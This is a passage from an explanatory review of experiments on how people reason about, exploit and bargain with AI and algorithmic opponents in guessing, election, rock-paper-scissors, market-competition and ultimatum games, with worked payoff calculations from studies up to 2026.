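Expecting zero cost the students nothing, because both models picked 50. Against other opponents, the same belief can be expensive. This table shows what a player wins in the three-player game from each of four choices:

| Opponents' numbers | Choosing 0 | Choosing 10 | Choosing 20 | Choosing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | £3 | £3 | £3 | £3 |
| 0 and 50 | £1.50 | £3 | £3 | £3 |
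| 22 and 22 | £3 | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| 22 and 50 | £0 | £0 | £3 | £0 |
| 0 and 0 | £1 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

If one model picks 0 and the other 50, a player who picks 10 wins outright, because the average is 20 and the target is 13.3. Any other whole number from 1 to 39 would also win outright, while 0 would only tie with the model that picked 0. If both models pick 0, any positive number loses, because the target is closer to 0 than to that number.

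A player has the fewest winning choices when one model picks 22 and the other picks 50. Only 19, 20 and 21 win outright. Picking 0 lowers the target to 16, which is closer to 22 than to 0, so the player earns nothing. Zero is therefore risky for someone who is unsure how far the models will reason, because it does badly when one reasons a little and the other doesn't reason at all.

Suppose each model independently picks 0 with probability *z* and 50 otherwise. A player then earns more on average by choosing 0 than by choosing 10 only if *z* is above three-quarters. Choosing 10 wins £3 unless both models pick 0, so it earns an average of £3(1 − *z*²). Choosing 0 earns £3 when both models pick 50, £1.50 when they differ and £1 when both pick 0, for an average of £(*z*² − 3*z* + 3).

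The answer changes if the two models always pick the same number. Then 0 is at least as good as 10, because it earns £1 in the one case where 10 earns nothing. Two models that learned from much the same text may well pick the same number. Here, ChatGPT and Claude both picked 50.

### An election game with language models among the entrants

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget across several contests at once. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) sets the game in an imaginary election, where two candidates each distribute 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Any fixed plan loses to some other plan, so a good choice depends on what opponents are likely to do.

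In autumn 2025 the researchers recruited volunteers through YouTube and social networks, with signed science books and a lunch as prizes. Each volunteer submitted one form with a plan for each of three tournaments. The form explained that the first tournament would include only people's plans, the second would add one plan from each of several language models, and the third would have equal numbers of plans from models and people. Every plan played every other plan in its tournament once. The tournaments had 205, 207 and 207 valid human plans.

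Dagaev and colleagues sorted the plans into levels by counting the states that received more than 11 trips. An even split gives 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth, and counts as level 0. A player who expects an even split can abandon one state and send at least 12 trips to each of the other eight, which is level 1. At each further level, the player abandons one more state. At level 4, the player concentrates on five states, the fewest that make up a majority.

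| Level of the plan | People, first tournament | People, second tournament | People, third tournament | Models, third tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 4.4% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 18.1% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Level 4 | 54.6% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 18.8% |
| Above level 4 | 21.5% | 27.0% | 26.5% | 13.0% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because some plans fit none of the levels.)

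People hardly changed their plans when language models joined. About half of the human plans were at level 4 throughout, though the share fell by about six percentage points between the first and third tournaments. Dagaev and colleagues found that the last digits of the numbers people entered, which reflect habits such as a liking for round numbers, also barely changed. The share ending in zero was 28.6% in the first tournament and 30.3% in the third.

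These comparisons are of whole groups, though, and the researchers report no test of whether individuals changed their plans. If some people moved up a level and others moved down, the totals would look much the same. Volunteers could also easily repeat a plan, because they entered all three in a row without seeing any results in between. Under Alaoui and Penta's model, some may have kept the same plan because they had already reached their own reasoning limit.

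Treating the models like people was a mistake about how they play. More than a quarter of the models' plans in the third tournament were at level 0, four times the human share. But it seems to have cost people little. Level-1 plans, which are the natural reply to an even split, did win more states as models joined, rising from 4.4 out of nine per match to 5.6. Level-4 plans rose only from 4.7 to 4.9. A match counts the same however many states the winner takes, however, and by that measure level 4 was still the best place to be. In the third tournament, level-4 plans earned about 44 more points than level-0 plans, with one point for each match won, while levels 1 to 3 did no better than level 0 beyond what chance could explain. (Only about three people entered a level-1 plan, so the data say little about how well that reply could have done.)

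People took all top ten places in each tournament, and Dagaev and colleagues conclude that humans outperform language models at this game. That is true on average, but the models' scores varied widely. Each plan in the third tournament played 413 matches, so the average score was 206.5. The winning human plan scored 357. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 291, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 averaged 277 and 268. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 178, and two of the smaller versions of Meta's Llama averaged about 70 each.

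A player told only that the opponents were "language models" could therefore have been facing some of the weakest entrants or some of the strongest. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well play better.

### Models that credit people with too much reasoning

Language models can also misjudge people. Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 sixteen versions of the guessing game that earlier researchers had run with human players, repeating each version 50 times. The prompt described the opponents and told the model it had the same skills and education as they did.

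In Nagel's game with a target of two-thirds of the average guess, the students' guesses averaged 36.7. When playing against opponents described as those students, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini averaged 22, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16, Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 and Llama 4 Maverick 3. Guesses that low make sense against opponents who reason further than the students did.

Overestimating people still led to smaller errors than thinking too little about them. Against those students, the target would have been about 24. The two GPT-4o models missed it by only about 2 points, Claude by about 8 and Gemini by about 9. The average student missed by 12, and only Llama did worse, missing by 20.

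Ability is no easier to separate from expectation in a model than in a person, but the models' answers contain some clues. The models changed their guesses sensibly when the description of their opponents changed. In a game with a target of half the average, Claude's guesses averaged 21 against people with low scores on a test of careful thinking, and 5 against people with high scores. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the 4,000 written explanations, and it classified all but 23 as referring to other players' reasoning or to the equilibrium. But the models seem to have been better at imagining how opponents think than at noticing when that thinking doesn't matter, since none of the 500 explanations in two-player games pointed out that a guess of zero cannot lose there.

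One of these games was very close to Barak and Costa-Gomes's game. It had three players and a target of 0.7 times the average, and the prompt described the opponents as people who were neither angry nor sad. Gemini and Llama nearly always chose zero. Claude averaged 10, GPT-4o 23 and GPT-4o mini 30. So the students who expected zero in 2024 were wrong about the models they faced, but they would have been about right if they had faced Gemini and Llama a year later. Against those two models, anyone who picked a positive number would usually have lost the whole prize.

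Even this result depended on the wording. Rewriting the same game with synonyms raised Llama's average from almost zero to 13. Results also varied with model size. In the two-thirds version of Nagel's game, the average guess among older Llama models fell from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest. With this much variation within one family of models, a single belief about how far "AI" reasons is unlikely to hold for AI in general.

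### Why two studies of the same game disagree

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the average prediction for GPT-4o was 48.6, almost the same as for other people. This suggests that people don't expect an AI to reason further than a human, though the British students apparently did expect it to.

Part of the gap comes from comparing a prediction with a choice. In a large group, the best choice for a player who expects an average of 48.6 from everyone else is about 32, and against GPT-4o's true average of 24.1 it would be about 16. In a group of three, the best choice is 4*m*/7, where *m* is the average expected from the other two, so an expectation of 48.6 gives about 28.

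Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of the average the students expected. Their average choice of 29 against people corresponds to an expected average of about 51, and their 23 against the models corresponds to about 40. Without the zeros, their average choice against the models was 27.2, which corresponds to about 48, almost exactly what the Americans predicted. Most of the students may therefore have expected no more reasoning from the models than the Americans did, with a minority expecting the models to choose zero and pulling the average down. These estimates are rough because Barak and Costa-Gomes never asked the students to predict the models' numbers, and nobody had to hit the target exactly to win.

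The two studies also recruited very different people. He and colleagues recruited adults across the United States, with an average age of 37, whose own guesses averaged 50.7, as level-0 players' guesses would. Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited university students with an average age of 23, mostly from quantitative subjects other than economics.

This difference could matter a good deal because people project their own reasoning onto the AI. In the American study, people who guessed 10 points lower themselves predicted that GPT-4o would guess about 4 points lower. If the same relationship held for the students, who guessed 29 against one another, they would predict about 40 for the AI, which is also the figure their choices imply. The match is partly luck, since the two games had different numbers of players. Still, the students need not have thought more highly of AI than the Americans did.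 They may simply have reasoned further themselves and assumed the models would too.

The students also had more help and more reason to think than the Americans did. They passed a quiz on the rules, had a calculator with a button for multiplying by two-thirds, and had already played several versions of the game before they played against the models. Their sessions lasted about an hour and a half, while the Americans took 13 minutes on average to make nine choices and ten predictions. The Americans competed for $5 in sessions of 100 people, while the students had only two opponents for each £3 prize.

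The descriptions of the AI also differed. The students read that they were playing two "advanced" chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The Americans read about an unnamed chatbot that was answering for a busy user. Their instructions called it a powerful decision-making agent, which gave them some reason to think it capable, but also described it as a helpful assistant that strictly follows instructions.

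It also matters whom the AI was playing. GPT-4o played against the American participants, whose guesses averaged about 50, so its best guess was about 34 and zero would have been a poor one. In the students' game, two of the three players were AI systems, and a student could reasonably suppose that each would expect the other to reason well. Someone who thought highly of AI therefore had good reason to predict zero in the students' game and a much higher number in the American one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Americans' prediction of 48.6 was well above 34.

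Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The best explanation is probably that the participants differed. Most people seem to expect an AI to reason about as far as a person does, and the exceptions are probably those who can reason their way to zero on their own. A direct test would ask the same people to predict an AI's number and then play against it, with half told that the AI is advanced and half told nothing about its ability.

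## Working out an AI opponent's strategy over repeated play

Players in the guessing and election games faced each AI opponent once and got no feedback. In a repeated game, a player who misjudges an AI at first can correct the mistake by watching what it does. People do this fairly well against simple programs, as long as they suspect the program is reacting to them. Some language models now find the pattern in an opponent's play faster than people do.

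### Inferring a strategy from moves

Theory of mind is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, goals and next move. One common way to model it is as Bayesian inference. The player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every move:

P(strategy | moves) ∝ P(moves | strategy) · P(strategy)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each strategy, the player multiplies the probability that it would produce the observed moves by how likely the strategy seemed beforehand, then scales the results to add up to 1.

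Suppose someone is playing rock-paper-scissors against an unknown program. The player thinks there is an 80% chance that it plays at random and a 20% chance that it is a copier, which repeats the player's previous move nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the other two. In the first three rounds, the player chooses rock, paper and scissors, and the program chooses paper, rock and paper.

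- Round one gives no information, because there was no earlier move to copy.
- In rounds two and three, the program repeated the player's previous move. A random program would do that twice with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11, and a copier with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.09 for random play and 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.16 for copying. Scaled to add up to 1, these are about 35% and 65%.

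The player's last move was scissors, so the chance that the program plays scissors next is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 1/3, or about 70%. The best response is rock, which wins 70% of the time and loses 15%.

Acting on this suspicion does no harm if the program is actually playing randomly, because every move then does equally well. The risk is that the program is using a strategy that isn't on the list. A player who always chooses the move that would beat their own last one will play rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order, and a program that tracks its opponent's habits would soon exploit that. The player can't use the formula to detect such a program, because a strategy that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the program does.

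### Modeling the opponent's model

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, built programs that track their opponents in this way at different depths. The game was hide-and-seek, in which a hider picks one of two places and a seeker guesses which.

- The 0-ToM program (ToM stands for theory of mind) estimates how often the seeker looks in each place and hides in the other. It does not consider why the seeker looks where they do.
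- The 1-ToM program treats the seeker as a 0-ToM player. It works out what such a seeker would have come to expect from its own past hiding places, and hides where that seeker won't look.
- The 2-ToM program allows for a seeker of either type, and learns from the seeker's moves which one it faces.

A program that is unsure of its opponent's depth weighs the possibilities:

P(next move) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(depth *j* | moves) · P(next move | depth *j*)

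This is where these programs differ from a player in level-k reasoning, who makes one assumption about the opponent's depth and never revises it.

Devaine and colleagues then analyzed how 26 people in Paris played against these three programs and a fourth opponent that chose randomly but picked one option 65% of the time. Each person played every opponent for 60 rounds described as hide-and-seek and another 60 described as a choice between two slot machines. In both versions, they had 1.3 seconds to choose and then saw which option had been right.

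The laboratory didn't allow deception, so the researchers never said that the hiders were human. They told participants, who were in a room with others doing the same task, that they would play "four different players". No participant voiced suspicion.

Participants scored one point for each right choice and lost one for each wrong choice, so guessing would average zero. They averaged +1.79 per 60 rounds at hide-and-seek and −1.28 at the slot machines. The difference is small, about one and a half more right choices in 60 at hide-and-seek, but it was enough to separate a net win from a net loss. At hide-and-seek, participants broke even with 2-ToM and beat every other opponent. At the slot machines, they lost to both 1-ToM and 2-ToM.

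The slot-machine players tended to repeat their last choice and to pick whichever option had just won, habits that a learning opponent can exploit. They hardly improved over the 60 rounds, although they were losing. Some said afterwards that the machines followed complex, predetermined sequences. They seem to have thought it very unlikely that the machines were reacting to them, so after each loss they looked for another fixed pattern.

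People did no better against the random opponent when they thought it was a person, which counts against the alternative explanation that they were simply trying harder. A more serious weakness is that hide-and-seek always came first, so the slot-machine scores may partly reflect tiredness. The statistical test also did not confirm that the description mattered more against some opponents than others.

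A later experiment supports that last point more clearly. In *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020) gave the same games to 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults. The hide-and-seek description helped the non-autistic group only against 1-ToM and 2-ToM, the two programs that model their opponent's reasoning. The autistic group played about equally well under both descriptions, and beat 0-ToM by more than the non-autistic group did. Changing the financial incentives made no difference to either group, which is further evidence that effort is not the explanation.

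Neither experiment described the opponent as an AI, and the two descriptions differed in more than one way. Hide-and-seek suggested both that the opponent was a person and that it was trying to win. It may be only the second belief that helps. If so, someone who hears that an AI learns from their moves might do as well as the hide-and-seek players, while someone who thinks of an AI as a machine running through a fixed sequence might do as badly as the slot-machine players. (People can also adjust when an opponent changes depth during play. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most participants did so, though some much more than others.)

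### Which programs people can exploit

In the 90 experiments that March reviewed, players nearly always knew that they faced a computer. They often learned to exploit it, even when they had heard little about how it worked. This holds for programs that play a fixed but poor strategy and for many that adapt by a simple learning rule. Players can't exploit a program that plays the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. For example, if it picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every reply earns the same on average.

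*Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) describes several of the older experiments. In one by Fox, a program chose one of two options 60% of the time for 200 rounds. Participants gave the best reply about half the time at first and about 75% of the time by the end. In an earlier experiment of their own, Shachat and Swarthout varied how far a program departed from its equilibrium strategy of choosing one option two-thirds of the time. People began to exploit this once the program was off by more than 15%.

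People have also beaten fictitious play, a learning rule that tallies the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to that tally. The tally changes slowly, so the program tends to make the same move many times in a row, and a player can predict it. In an experiment by Messick, participants earned more than the equilibrium payoff against such a program, and more still when its tally covered only the last five rounds.

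March's finding that people act more selfishly and more rationally against computers comes largely from experiments in which the program played an equilibrium or replayed human choices, and participants usually knew at least part of its rule. The evidence that people can exploit programs comes mainly from different experiments, in which participants knew little about the program but had 100 rounds or more to study it. These experiments usually didn't include human opponents for comparison. Of the ten studies that March lists on games where players need to be unpredictable, only two compared computer opponents with human ones. People can evidently find a program's weaknesses, but these experiments don't show that doing so is easier than finding another person's.

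### Leading a learning algorithm

When an opponent learns, a player can choose moves that teach it to behave in a way that benefits the player. Economists call this strategic teaching. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) tested this with more than 600 people, most of whom played online for a place on a high-score table.

Each participant ran a firm that competed with one other firm for 40 rounds. Both firms chose how much to produce, and the price was 109 minus their combined output. Each unit cost 1 to make, so a firm producing *q* against a rival producing *r* earned *q*(108 − *q* − *r*) as long as the price was above zero. In the Nash equilibrium both produce 36 and earn 1,296. Participants knew that a computer ran the other firm using a fixed algorithm, but they didn't know which of five algorithms it used. The table gives average outputs in the main online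 version.

| Algorithm | How it sets its output | People's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the rival's last output | 52 | 28 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to a tally of the rival's past outputs | 46 | 32 |
| Trial and error | Keeps moving in one direction while profit rises, then reverses | 49 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favors outputs that have earned it the most so far | 47 | 36 |
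| Imitation | Copies whichever firm earned more in the last round | 46 | 48 |

The best-response algorithm was easy to lead. It responds to an output of *q* by producing (108 − *q*)/2, so a player who keeps producing 54 brings its output down to 27. The player then earns 1,458 a round and the algorithm earns 729. To keep this lead, the player has to resist cutting output to 40, which would earn 1,640 for a single round. The algorithm would then raise its own output to 34, and the player would lose the advantage.

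One participant found a better strategy, which was to produce 108, 70, 54 and 42 units in a repeating cycle. Producing 108 floods the market and loses the player 108 points, but the algorithm responds by producing nothing. The player then earns 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 points over the next three rounds as the algorithm gradually resumes production. The cycle averages 1,520 points a round, only two fewer than the best possible four-round cycle. The participant commented on two of their games, writing "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

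Fictitious play could be led in the same way, but more slowly, because the player had to build up a record of high outputs before the program cut its own. Nine of the ten highest scores were earned against reinforcement learning, mostly through luck, because it sometimes got stuck at a very low output and left the market to its opponent. The average participant, however, earned less against it than against best response, fictitious play or trial and error.

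No participant managed to lead the imitation algorithm to their advantage, and even the best earned less than the equilibrium profit against it. Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. If the player produces 54, the algorithm copies it, the price falls to the cost of production and both earn nothing. Producing less than the algorithm doesn't help either, because the algorithm then earns more than the player and doesn't change its output. A player who mistakes this algorithm for one that plays a best response can expect 1,458 points a round and end up with roughly zero.

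Dürsch and colleagues say that people exploited the other four algorithms, meaning that people earned more than the algorithms did. First-time players still averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296, even against best response, fictitious play and trial and error. At least a quarter of them tried widely varying outputs in the early rounds, which is a sensible way to identify an algorithm but probably cost them some profit. Players who came back for another game generally did better, and averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play.

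People also seem to play more aggressively against algorithms than against one another. Laboratory participants who played algorithms and were paid by results produced 17% more than the equilibrium, while participants in a similar experiment with human rivals produced 9% less on average. Online players produced even more against the algorithms, probably because they weren't paid by results, since laboratory players on a flat fee did the same. The comparison with human rivals is only rough because the two experiments differed in length and in the details of the market. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may expect a human rival to be harder to fool, or may feel that dominating a person is unfair, but their data can't separate that belief from that social preference.

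Shachat and Swarthout studied algorithms that were much harder to lead. They had pairs of people play each other for 23 rounds, then secretly replaced each person's opponent with a learning algorithm. One algorithm used reinforcement learning. The other, called experience-weighted attraction, also uses the payoffs it would have earned from moves it didn't make. The researchers had tuned both to match how earlier participants had learned, and used games in which a predictable player can be exploited.

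When a person favored one option too much, the algorithms detected it more reliably than human opponents did and shifted toward the best reply, but too little to raise their earnings. Even against a participant who always chose the same option, the algorithm gave the best reply only about 70% of the time. In four of six comparisons, the algorithms earned about as much as people in the same role, and in the other two they earned less. Shachat and Swarthout attribute those two shortfalls mainly to how little the algorithms adjusted, not to better human play. In most cases, people chose each option about as often as they did against a human.

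Together, the two studies suggest that to be easy to lead, an algorithm has to react strongly and predictably, in a direction that helps the player. Best response does this, while imitation reacts strongly but in the wrong direction. The algorithms that Shachat and Swarthout used had long memories and chose partly at random, so a player's recent moves had little effect on the algorithms' next moves.

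### Language models that find patterns faster than people

All of these algorithms follow rules that fit in a line or two, whereas language models can look for patterns of many kinds. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people. The human data came from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Some programs followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Others searched the opponent's past moves for patterns and played to beat the move they predicted. Four language models then played the same programs, with instructions based on those given to the people.

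Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. The models found the patterns much sooner, but once people had learned to exploit a rule-following program, they won about as often. The three models also did better against two complicated programs that people hardly beat. Against the two hardest pattern-searching programs, people won less often than they would have by choosing at random, while the three models won slightly more often. The fourth model, the smaller GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

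To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves computer programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's moves. The program that best fitted people's moves counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models recorded which move tended to follow which, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order, a simple count shows each move a third of the time, which looks random, but a record of which move follows which reveals the pattern. People could still learn from which of their own replies had won, but that probably takes longer. Wang and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses about how each player chose, since a program can predict moves well without working the way the player does.

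They describe the frontier models as capable of deeper strategic behavior than humans. In this game, that means keeping a more detailed record of the opponent, not taking more steps of "I think that you think", because none of the best-fitting programs, for people or for models, considered what the opponent might predict about the player. Devaine and colleagues, by contrast, found that 2-ToM best described their hide-and-seek players. The instructions may explain some of this difference. Brockbank and Vul told participants that their opponents' strategies were fixed, which gave participants little reason to think an opponent was studying them, though some opponents were.

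The older finding that people exploit machines still holds for the simple algorithms it was based on, but it is a poor guide to current language models. It would have fit earlier language models better. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a ten-round version of the game, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. Someone who judged AI opponents by those models would underestimate current ones.

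However, Wang and colleagues never had people play the models, so the models' advantage over people against simple programs may not carry over to games against people. If the models do track an opponent without accounting for the possibility that the opponent is tracking them, a person could in principle trap a model by repeating a pattern until the model starts to exploit it, then playing the move that beats the model's reply. Suddenly changing strategy might also work. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, language models took longer than people to adapt when their opponent's strategy changed halfway through.

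Direct evidence on whether people can do this is hard to find. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also tested language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors, but only against one another and two simple programs. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either GPT-5.2 or another person, but in that game both sides can gain by cooperating. None of these studies had people play a language model repeatedly in a game where one side can win only by outguessing the other, so they can't show how much people would lose by expecting the model to be as easy to lead as the best-response algorithm.

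## Offers and rejections in ultimatum and alternating-offer bargaining

People refuse low offers from a computer less often than they refuse the same offers from a person. Sally Blount reported evidence of this in 1995, as did Alan Sanfey and colleagues in 2003. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders nearly always accept a fair split and often refuse offers of less than 40% of the money, but they refuse significantly less often when they believe they are playing a computer. Some later experiments with AI counterparts have also found fewer refusals, while others have found more.

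A responder who turns down $3 out of $10 gives up $3, whether a person or a program proposed the split. In a game with a single offer, the responder can't lose money by wrongly predicting what the AI will do, because the AI has already made its offer. If people still respond differently to humans and computers, the reason must be what they care about, including whether they think somebody meant to cheat them.

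*How social cognition can inform social decision making* gives two possible reasons why people refuse offers from a person more often than offers from a computer. They may refuse as a punishment, which makes more sense against a person. They may also refuse in order to get better offers later, since a person may respond by offering more, while a computer might repeat the same offer. This second reason makes sense only when there are later offers to influence, and it depends on a belief about the opponent that can be false.

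Unlike responders, proposers have to guess how low an offer the other side will accept. If bargainers lose money by misjudging an AI, they are more likely to do so when making offers than when answering them.

### Single offers from an AI

In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 people recruited online each received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. About half read that the offer came from another participant, and the rest read that it came from a recently developed AI. People were more likely to accept the offer if they thought it came from an AI (49.2%) than if they thought it came from a person (37.5%).

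The researchers think people decide less emotionally when they see their opponent as rational. They had already asked 100 other people to rate how a typical AI and a typical person make decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The AI scored 8.35 and the person 4.33. Participants in the ultimatum game rated their opponents similarly, and these ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in acceptance. But they gave the ratings after deciding, so some may have described the proposer in a way that justified their decision. The researchers also acknowledge that people may expect less fairness from an AI, or hold it less responsible.

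*AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants in which people blamed an AI less than a person for an unfair split. Participants who had received an unfair split from an AI were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair human in a later, unrelated decision.

Even so, half of the people offered 10 cents by an AI turned it down. Rejecting the offer could not earn them more, whatever they expected the AI to do, because the game was over. The researchers suggest that some people dislike an unequal split whoever proposes it, which seems the most natural explanation.

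Other experiments found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports on experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money as often to punish unfair machines as to punish unfair humans, and tended to get just as angry. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, had people make and answer offers against humans and against algorithms that imitated human behavior, maximized their own gains, or came with no explanation. People generally treated all the algorithms like humans.

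An algorithm that maximizes its gains should accept almost any positive amount, while one that imitates people will often refuse a low offer. A proposer who offers both of them 40% is giving the first far more than necessary, which is a mistake unless the proposer simply wants to be fair.

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), participants played 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. They were more likely to reject an offer below half if it came from an AI rather than a human, and they also felt worse when the AI made such an offer. However, they were more likely to reject an offer above half if it came from a human. This second result suggests that people care less about an AI's payoff, since someone who feels awkward about taking more than their share from a person may not mind taking it from a machine.

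*For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 480 participants in which responders chose whom to bargain with. The options included another human, a human with an AI decision aid and an AI acting on its own. Many responders preferred a human even when it cost them money. This was a mistake if they wrongly expected worse offers from the AI, but not if they knew what they were giving up and simply disliked bargaining with AI. Erlei and colleagues favor the second explanation, and their subtitle describes people overriding their economic self-interest.

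### Why the results differ

The number of rounds probably explains some of the disagreement. The 10-cent offer was made once, while Borthakur and colleagues ran 21 rounds, so a refusal could be an attempt to get a better offer next time. People may see more point in doing this now that many think of AI as something that learns, whereas the older argument was that they wouldn't bother with a computer. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* mentions an experiment by Treiman and colleagues in which participants tried to train an AI to be fair over many rounds.

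If people refused in order to teach the AI something, some of them may have misjudged it, because they gave up money for nothing if the AI doesn't adjust. Borthakur and colleagues propose instead that people's ability to control their own reactions plays a larger role with AI. In their data, heart rate variability was more closely linked to refusals of low offers from AI than from humans.

The experiments also differ in how unfair the offers were. An offer of 10% is close to an insult when a person makes it, so responders could blame the proposer much less if it is labeled an AI. With milder offers, the label may make less difference.

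Ozkes and colleagues found one exception to their general result. People were more willing to give up a higher payoff when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Refusing an AI's offer normally hurts nobody else, but when a person receives the AI's earnings, a refusal takes money from that person too.

### Three stages against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues tested both the AI label and the human beneficiary in a longer game, where a refusal leads to a counteroffer. They split 78 participants, mostly students, into three groups of 26. Members of one group bargained with each other, the second group bargained with GPT-5.4, and the third bargained with GPT-5.4 with a rule under which its earnings could go to another participant. Everyone played ten rounds, with a random role each time, and one round counted for payment at 40 yen a point.

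The players divided 100 points under the three-stage rules described earlier, with each stage of delay leaving a first player's points worth δ₁ = 0.6 of their previous value and a second player's worth δ₂ = 0.4. In symbols, the solution for two selfish players is

opening offer = 100 · δ₂ · (1 − δ₁) = 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16.

The first player therefore keeps 84. The actual splits were much more even.

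| | Against a human | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4 with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average points for a human moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for a human moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
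| First mover's share of the points earned | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| Rounds that ended with no deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered one another, and far fewer proposed an even split with it. Fu and colleagues mention a similar result from Dvorak and colleagues, in which proposers offered less when a language model decided whether to accept.

Moving first helped in all three groups, and it helped more against the AI. But the difference in points comes largely from rounds that ended without a deal. In 11 of the 130 rounds between humans, neither player got anything. Without those rounds, first movers who faced humans averaged about 56 points, the same as those who faced GPT-5.4. People who faced the AI kept a larger share of each deal but lost some of that gain to delay, because GPT-5.4 rejected 20 of their 130 opening offers.

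### When a low offer is a mistake

Offering an AI less than you would offer a human is a mistake only if the AI refuses often enough to cancel the gain. Fu and colleagues collected the data needed to check this by giving GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each, with the same prompt as in the experiment. It almost never accepted very low offers and almost always accepted 39 or more.

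When it refused, it usually offered the human 60 points at stage two, which were worth 36 after the delay. If *a* is the chance that GPT-5.4 accepts an offer of *x*, the proposer can expect about

*a* · (100 − *x*) + (1 − *a*) · 36 points.

| Opening offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected points | Shortfall from an offer of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | close to 0% | about 36 | about 25 |
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 | 13.5 |
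| 30 | 62% | 57.1 | 4.4 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 | – |
| 50 | close to 100% | about 50 | about 11.5 |

The best offers are in the middle to high thirties. The students offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2, so they were right on average to offer it less than the roughly 42 they offered one another. An offer of 42 would have earned about 58.

Individual students still made mistakes, some by offering too much and others by offering too little. Human first movers averaged 56.3 points against GPT-5.4, about five fewer than they would have earned by always offering 38. An offer of 30 would have been better than 38 only if GPT-5.4 had accepted it more than 75% of the time. The counteroffer limited the loss from such errors. If a refusal had ended the game and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, students would have lost about 17 points by offering 30, instead of 4.

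The belief that would have lost people the most points in this game is that an AI is perfectly selfish and rational. Someone who believed that would offer 16 and expect to keep 84, but would usually end up with 36. GPT-5.4 was instructed to earn as many points as possible, yet it turned down offers that a selfish player should accept. When it refused 24 points and asked to keep 40 at stage two, it gave up 24 points for a counteroffer worth only 16 to it. In the live games it refused 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of those cases its own counteroffer would have left it with less than it had refused.

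GPT-5.4's explanations contain a similar mistake. In one typical answer, it wrote that a responder who refuses can get at most 16 points, by taking everything at stage three. That overlooks stage two, where taking everything would be worth 40. This faulty reasoning happens to produce the same number as the selfish benchmark. Asking for explanations also made the model less consistent. It opened with 40 in 97% of the live games, but in only 75% of 260 separate runs in which it had to give its reasons. In another 10% of those runs, it opened with 16.

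With a different model or prompt, an offer of 38 could be far too high or too low. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* reports that language models playing the ultimatum game sometimes maximize profit, sometimes choose much as people do, and sometimes give away unusually large shares. Their choices depend on the stakes and on whether the opponent is a human or an AI. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 little more than the rules, while a company would probably tune its negotiator more carefully.

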